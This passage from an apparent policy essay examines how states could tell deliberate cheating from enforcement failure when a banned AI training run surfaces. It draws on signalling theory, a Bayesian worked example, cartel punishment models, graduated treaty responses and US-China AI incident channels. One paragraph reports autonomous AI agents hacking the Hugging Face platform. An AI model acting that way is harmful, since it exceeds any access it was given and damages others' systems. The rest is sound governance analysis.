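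Outsiders know far more about Khan's deals than about China's illegal gas producers, most of whom nobody ever found. Yet only Khan's case is still in dispute, mainly because Pakistan had more to gain than China and kept foreign investigators away. A breach of an AI limit would probably resemble Khan's case in both respects.

### Signs of intent, and which ones a state can fake

Game theorists treat a signal as informative only if a liar would find it harder to send than an honest party would. A denial fails this test. A prompt prosecution does somewhat better, but a government that had secretly ordered a training run could still arrest the managers, try them in secret and release them a year later. Pakistan pardoned Khan the day after he confessed on television. Public trials and charges against officials are harder to stage, because an official who had only followed orders would have a strong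 reason to say so in court. Speed can also mislead, because police who arrest the right engineers within hours of a rival's complaint may have known all along where to look.

A small illegal training run is more likely than a large one to be the work of a rogue firm, because a state that risks its reputation will usually want a model worth the risk. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 100 megawatts for nine months, and a government that owns the electricity grid could not plausibly claim to have missed it. But a cheating state could divide its project among front companies, and it will need fewer chips as training methods improve, so a small run will become weaker evidence of the state's innocence every year.

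Government funding for a developer is weak evidence that the state backed a violation, because the United States and China both buy from their leading developers and invest in technology companies. A rival would need to find support tied to the banned run itself, such as a ministry's payment for the chips it used. A careful government would route the money through a bank loan or overpay for an unrelated contract. The power supply is harder to disguise, because someone had to approve the connection and investigators can ask who.

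A state's motive for wanting a banned model is weak evidence that it cheated, because the firm has a motive too. The government's conduct after the discovery is better evidence. If its army is using the model six months later, the government has at least accepted the benefits of the breach. If the army doesn't appear to be using it, that is weaker evidence that the government was not involved, because the army could be using a copy in secret.

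Surrendering chips would be a more expensive gesture. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s cost about $300 million, and the state would also lose some of its capacity to repeat the run. A rich government might still accept those losses to get a finished model, since handing over the chips does not delete the weights.

Early access for foreign investigators is the hardest sign of innocence to fake, because a guilty government cannot be sure what the engineers will say or what a forgotten log contains. With two months to prepare, it could coach the witnesses and wipe the machines, so access within days is much stronger evidence. Refusal is harder to interpret. Pakistan had a bomb programme to hide as well as Khan's business, and an honest government might refuse because the same building holds unrelated military work. Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on inspectors from a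 third country and on what those inspectors may copy.

A government can also report a breach before anyone accuses it. A cheating state would normally keep quiet, so such a report is good evidence of honesty, unless the government had learned that a newspaper or a foreign intelligence service was about to expose the breach.

### A worked example of updating

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much such signs should change a rival's mind. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose a rival discovers a small banned run and begins with a 30 per cent suspicion that the government was behind it. The government then promptly prosecutes the firm. The rival believes that these signs appear with the following frequencies:

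| Sign | In enforcement failures | In state cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt prosecution | 70% | 30% |
| Small scale | 60% | 30% |

The rival starts with odds of 30 to 70 that the state cheated. Each sign multiplies those odds by its frequency in cheating divided by its frequency in failures:

odds = (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.30 ÷ 0.60) ≈ 0.092

The rival converts the odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives about 8 per cent. Two fairly ordinary signs have therefore removed most of the suspicion. The rival would learn the size of the run first, which would lower the probability to 18 per cent, and then wait months for the prosecution to lower it to 8.

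Cheating governments would notice that trials reassure their rivals. If they prosecuted in 60 per cent of cases instead of 30, a rival that saw the same two signs would put the chance of state cheating at about 16 per cent. If they prosecuted as often as honest governments do, a trial would be worthless as evidence, and the rival's estimate would return to 18 per cent.

The formula also assumes that the signs are independent, meaning that among cheating states, and among honest ones, those with small runs are no more likely to prosecute than those with large runs. That is doubtful, because a government planning to sacrifice a firm would probably choose a small one and prepare the trial in advance. Suppose 60 per cent of the cheating governments that prosecute have also kept the run small. Small size then no longer distinguishes them from honest governments, and the answer is again about 16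 per cent.

A rival's initial suspicion also matters. A rival that began at 60 per cent would end at 24 per cent after seeing the same evidence. If the run were large and nobody were prosecuted, a rival that began at 30 per cent would end at 64 per cent.

Nobody has real frequencies for this table, because seven cases are too few and successful cheating goes uncounted. Filling it in is still useful because a government must state what it would expect to see if its rival were innocent. An intelligence agency that treats a quick trial as a cover-up and a slow one as protection for the accused learns nothing from the trial's speed.

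Some AI incidents would leave rivals no time to work out whether a state was responsible. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from American and Chinese experts about AI systems that interfere with nuclear command networks or launch military cyber operations. Either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, and would be relying almost entirely on its existing suspicions. A banned training run takes days or weeks, which could give a rival more time to investigate, although it may discover the run only when the model is finished.

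### Punishing breaches when the cause is uncertain

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels. Edward Green and Robert Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that agree to restrict output but cannot see how much the others produce. Each firm sees only the market price, which falls if a member secretly sells too much but also if demand is weak. The firms can keep their agreement by setting a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all raise output for a fixed period, then go back to cooperating.

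If the threat of a price war works, no firm cheats, so every price war follows from weak demand. The firms know this, but they still have to fight each war, because secret selling would become profitable if they let low prices go unpunished.

An agreement on AI limits would often face the same difficulty. Suppose a country has 50 firms able to break the limit, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64 per cent. If rivals ended the agreement at the first breach, its chance of surviving three years would be less than 5 per cent, even if the government were honest. To limit breaches to one year in twenty, the government would have to cut each firm's annual risk to about 0.1 per cent.

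If the compute threshold were so high that only five firms could reach it, and each had a 2 per cent risk of a breach per year, there would be at least one breach in about 10 per cent of years. With a thousand owners of small clusters, an annual risk of 0.1 per cent each would bring that figure back to 63 per cent.

Excusing every breach would be no better, because a government that wanted a banned model could get one through a loyal firm willing to take the blame. Rivals could instead punish only when the number of breaches in a year reaches a set trigger. The table compares an honest government with one that stages one "accident" each year on top of the real ones, on the assumption that rivals detect every breach.

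| Rivals punish at | Honest state punished | State staging one accident punished |
|---|---|---|
| First breach of the year | 64% of years | Every year |
| Second | 26% | 64% |
| Third | 8% | 26% |
| Fourth | 2% | 8% |

If rivals punished a state at its third breach in a year, they would punish an honest state about once in 13 years. But a state that staged one accident a year would escape punishment three years out of four, and it may need only one banned model. Counting breaches works better against a state that gains a little from each violation, as a cartel member does, than against one that can get everything it wants from a single violation. Rivals would have to combine the count with evidence about each case.

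In *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), George Downs and David Rocke took a more lenient view of trade violations. Governments can't predict when an industry will demand protection so strongly that refusing would drive them from office. If the penalty for breaking a trade agreement is enormous, they will sign only shallow agreements or none. Downs and Rocke argued that a moderate penalty is better because it deters routine cheating but lets a government break the rule and accept the penalty when domestic pressure becomes extreme.

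A state could treat a moderate penalty as a fee for breaking AI limits. If France pays for a year of illegal steel tariffs, its trading partners recover some of the money they lost. A state that pays a penalty for a banned model still has the model. The argument for moderate penalties is therefore sound where a breach does limited, reversible damage, such as a late registration or a run slightly over a cautious threshold, but weak where one run could produce the system the agreement was meant to prevent.

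### Combining penalties with help

Jonas Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, argued from the European Union's record that penalties and technical help work best together. The EU clarifies its rules and helps governments apply them, but it also monitors compliance and can take governments to court.

For example, suppose better inspections would cost the country with 50 firms $100 million a year and cut each firm's annual risk of a breach from 2 per cent to 0.5. The chance of at least one breach in a year would fall from 64 per cent to 22. A government that cared only about its budget would pay for the inspections if the penalty for a year with a breach was more than about $240 million. If foreign partners paid half the cost, that threshold would fall to about $120 million.

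Without a penalty, that government would have no financial reason to pay even its half. With a penalty but no trained inspectors to hire, it would pay the penalty in 64 years out of a hundred without getting any better at preventing breaches. Offering aid also provides evidence of intent, because if a government turns down free inspectors after two breaches, it is much harder to believe that it lacked the means to prevent them.

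Loss of reputation is a further penalty, but it may be smaller than governments expect. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones 2002) argues that a state has several reputations rather than one. It gives the example of a teenager who fails to build a website. Neighbours who have known him for years conclude only that he overrates his programming, and still trust him to look after their house. Likewise, when a state breaks an agreement, other states trust it less only on agreements where they think the burden of compliance fluctuates in a similar way, and which they think the offender values no more than the one it broke.

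On this theory, a country whose firm trained a banned model would lose credibility in other agreements that depend on controlling firms, such as chip export controls. Partners would have less reason to doubt its promise not to test nuclear weapons, which the state can keep by itself. If they decided that the government had lied, they would presumably doubt that kind of promise too. An honest government therefore has a reason to admit incompetence quickly, even though doing so is embarrassing.

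Downs and Jones also doubt that many suspected violations never happened, because both sides want to avoid such damaging mistakes. But mistakes about the cause of a real breach could last much longer, because a cheating state wants its rivals to keep believing that its enforcement failed.

### Strict liability, due diligence and graduated responses

A treaty can specify in advance how much intent matters. Under strict liability, a state would be responsible for every banned run on its territory, so it could not excuse cheating by staging an accident. But in the 50-firm example, this rule would put an honest government in breach most years. It could also destabilise the agreement, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to a two-sided treaty to suspend it if the other party violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. One secret run by one firm could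 therefore give a rival lawful grounds to suspend the treaty.

Under a due diligence standard, an honest government would not be blamed for violations it had made reasonable efforts to prevent, but outsiders would have to judge those efforts by inspection records, staffing, budgets and responses to warnings. A dishonest government could look good on all of these measures while telling inspectors to avoid one building, and it might even look better than an honest government with an overworked ministry.

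Under a graduated system, rivals respond to what a government does after a breach, which they can observe more easily than what it intended beforehand. The steps might be:

1. After any breach, the government must stop the run within a day, report it, secure the weights and open the site to foreign inspectors.
2. If breaches recur or the government delays, it must accept more inspectors at its own expense and move more chips into monitored sites.
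3. If it refuses access or keeps using the model, other members stop selling it chips.
4. If they find that officials ordered or knowingly allowed the run, they impose the agreement's full sanctions.

Graduated responses seem the best of the three. Under them, a single breach would no longer end the agreement. They resemble how other governments handled CFC-11. In the 50-firm example, which averages one breach a year, the first step would become routine, and officials on both sides would get practice at it.

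A cheating state could keep cooperating just enough to stay on the first step, so repeated breaches should lead to tighter controls even when each explanation is believable. Rivals would also have to agree on what counts as delay. They should also reward prompt reporting, which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not do.

### Channels for explaining an incident

Governments would need a forum where they could explain a breach before a rival acted on its suspicions. The Soviet Union and the United States created one in 1972, the Standing Consultative Commission. It met privately in Geneva, usually twice a year, to discuss doubts about compliance with the treaty limiting missile defences and the accompanying freeze on offensive missile launchers.

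In 1973 American intelligence noticed new silos at Soviet missile fields that would have broken the freeze if they held missiles. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were protected control posts for launching the missiles nearby, and as more intelligence came in, the Americans concluded that this was true.

A second episode is closer to an involuntary breach. In early 1976 the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling old launchers it had to remove as new missile submarines entered service. American officials were preparing to complain when the Soviet side admitted that 41 launchers were late. It promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand to begin no more submarine sea trials until then. It kept both promises. The restriction on sea trials removed the advantage of being late, and the United States did not have to decide whether the delay had been deliberate.

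The commission could do much less with a government that was determined to lie. When the Americans questioned the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, Moscow insisted for six years that it was for tracking satellites. The Americans could at least see the radar by satellite throughout. Missile silos and radars also belonged to the state, so Soviet officials could find out the facts by asking their own armed forces. A government confronted with a company's secret training run may not know the facts for weeks, and its first explanation may be wrong. An AI channel would have to let governments correct their explanations without having every correction taken as proof of a lie.

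In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. At a meeting with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. The proposal left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The two sides held their first AI dialogue during the same round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

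Presidents Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' statements side by side. They are almost identical, but the White House refers to "SI incidents", using President Trump's term "super intelligence". Neither statement defines an incident. At the summit, the two governments also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

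The argument for the channel is that it requires little trust. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) cites Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, who said that named contacts, agreed categories of incident and emergency procedures could help the two sides establish facts and intentions early. One objection is that earlier hotlines have worked poorly. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, questioned whether the governments would use the system effectively.

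Lim and Kok also point out that the plan leaves out private companies, a serious gap because a company may be the first to know what happened. In July 2026, for example, a swarm of 700 autonomous OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If the agents had broken into a Chinese government network instead, Beijing would have wanted to know within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. American officials would have had to ask OpenAI, whose engineers might still have been working out what the agents had done.

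Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that, a week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

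Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States had restricted remote access to its chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the main disputes over AI chips unresolved. Bessent announced afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. AsiaOne's report of the announcement, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

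As announced, the channel is for warnings about accidents and attacks. A training run that exceeded an AI limit would not clearly qualify, since no rule yet bans such runs and a run can finish without harming anybody. For the channel to support an AI limit, each side would need a duty to answer questions as well as a right to send alerts. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal by an American research institute, comes closer because it includes consultation and review after an incident. Its working groups would include technical officials and industry representatives. The proposal is modeled on the existing forum in which the two countries' armed forces discuss encounters at sea.

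Rivals have to check the explanations they receive through a channel. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that each can check. It discusses verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure, and cautions that these methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. The paper has Chinese and Western co-authors, which at least shows that experts from both sides can work on the question together.

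Claims that rivals can check would help most in establishing the facts of a breach. A government might one day be able to prove that a cluster ran for only nine days, or that a set of chips never trained a large model. Such proof could not show what a minister knew, but it could rule out some explanations. If the firm blamed by its government turned out to own too few chips for the run, somebody else must have supplied the rest. Talks could also fail over such questions. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that talks are vulnerable to worries about each side's intent and about access and verification.

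### The realist reply

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power, would consider much of this effort misplaced. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics*, John Mearsheimer (2001) argued that states can never be certain of one another's intentions, which may turn from friendly to hostile. They can observe capabilities more reliably, so they prepare for what a rival could do. Applied to AI, this implies that a forbidden model is dangerous whoever trained it, because even a government horrified by the training run could seize the weights soon afterward.

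A rival can decide whether to punish by comparing the harm from its two possible mistakes. If leaving a cheat unpunished is *k* times as bad for the rival as punishing an honest government, punishment is the better choice on average once the probability of cheating exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + *k*). With *k* at 10, this threshold is 9 per cent. The rival in the updating example should then hold back at 8 per cent and punish at 16, so its decision depends on the evidence about prosecutions. With *k* at 20, the threshold falls below 5 per cent and the rival should punish in both cases. Ordinary signs of innocence therefore don't change the decision when the harm from missing a cheat is relatively high enough.

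This calculation leaves out how other governments would react. If honest governments learn that rivals will punish them even for breaches they had no part in, they will stop reporting breaches, and dangerous runs will take longer to find. Knowing whether the state intended the breach also helps rivals predict what else is hidden. A rogue firm probably has one secret cluster, whereas a state that cheats may have several and will try to protect them. An honest government is also by far the best placed to shut the run down. Its police can reach the site within an hour, while a foreign power would have to use sabotage or missiles and could start a war with a state that was trying to help.

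The realists are right that a government's intent should not change how other members deal with the model itself. In every case, they should insist that the government stop the run, account for every copy of the weights and let inspectors check. Intent should affect only the penalties added to this remedy. If an agreement kept the two separate, members could act on the capability within hours and take months to decide who was to blame.

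Even an honest government could not fully satisfy a realist, because it can't prove that no copy of the weights survives. It could place more of its chips under monitoring, so that anyone with a copy would have trouble running it at scale. But a single server can be enough to run a powerful model, and a rival that fears even one hidden copy would have reason to keep preparing for it long after accepting the government's explanation.
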